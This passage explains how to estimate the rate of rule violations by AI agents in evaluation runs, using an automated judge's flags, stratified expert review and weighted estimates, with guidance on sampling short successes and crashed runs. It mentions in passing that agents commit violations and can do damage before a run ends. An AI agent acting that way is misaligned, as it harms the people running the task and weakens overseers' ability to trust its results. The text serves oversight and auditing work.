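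Caldwell and colleagues' expert review shows the same correction on real data. Among runs that had not submitted the code, the expert read 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found violations in 36, all of them flagged runs. But the judge had flagged only 27% of the runs that had not submitted the code, so the weighted estimate is about 20%. The lack of violations in the unflagged sample suggests that the judge missed few, although if 5% of unflagged runs contained violations, a sample of 50 would still include none about 8% of the time.

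In the invented example, most of the uncertainty comes from the successes that the judge did not flag. Three violations in 60 runs give a 95% interval of about 1% to 14% for the violation rate, or between 7 and 92 violations in the whole group. An auditor who wants a better overall estimate should read more of these runs, even though most will be clean. If the goal is to find more examples of misconduct, the auditor should read the flagged failures.

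Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at suspiciously short successes and at runs that nearly reached a limit on messages or iterations. These are good places to find problems, but an auditor who picks runs this way should either leave them out of the estimate or give them their own group and weight. Runs that crashed or stopped early also need their own group. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs at the start of their worked example, which is reasonable for a study of finished attempts, but an agent can do damage before a run ends early.
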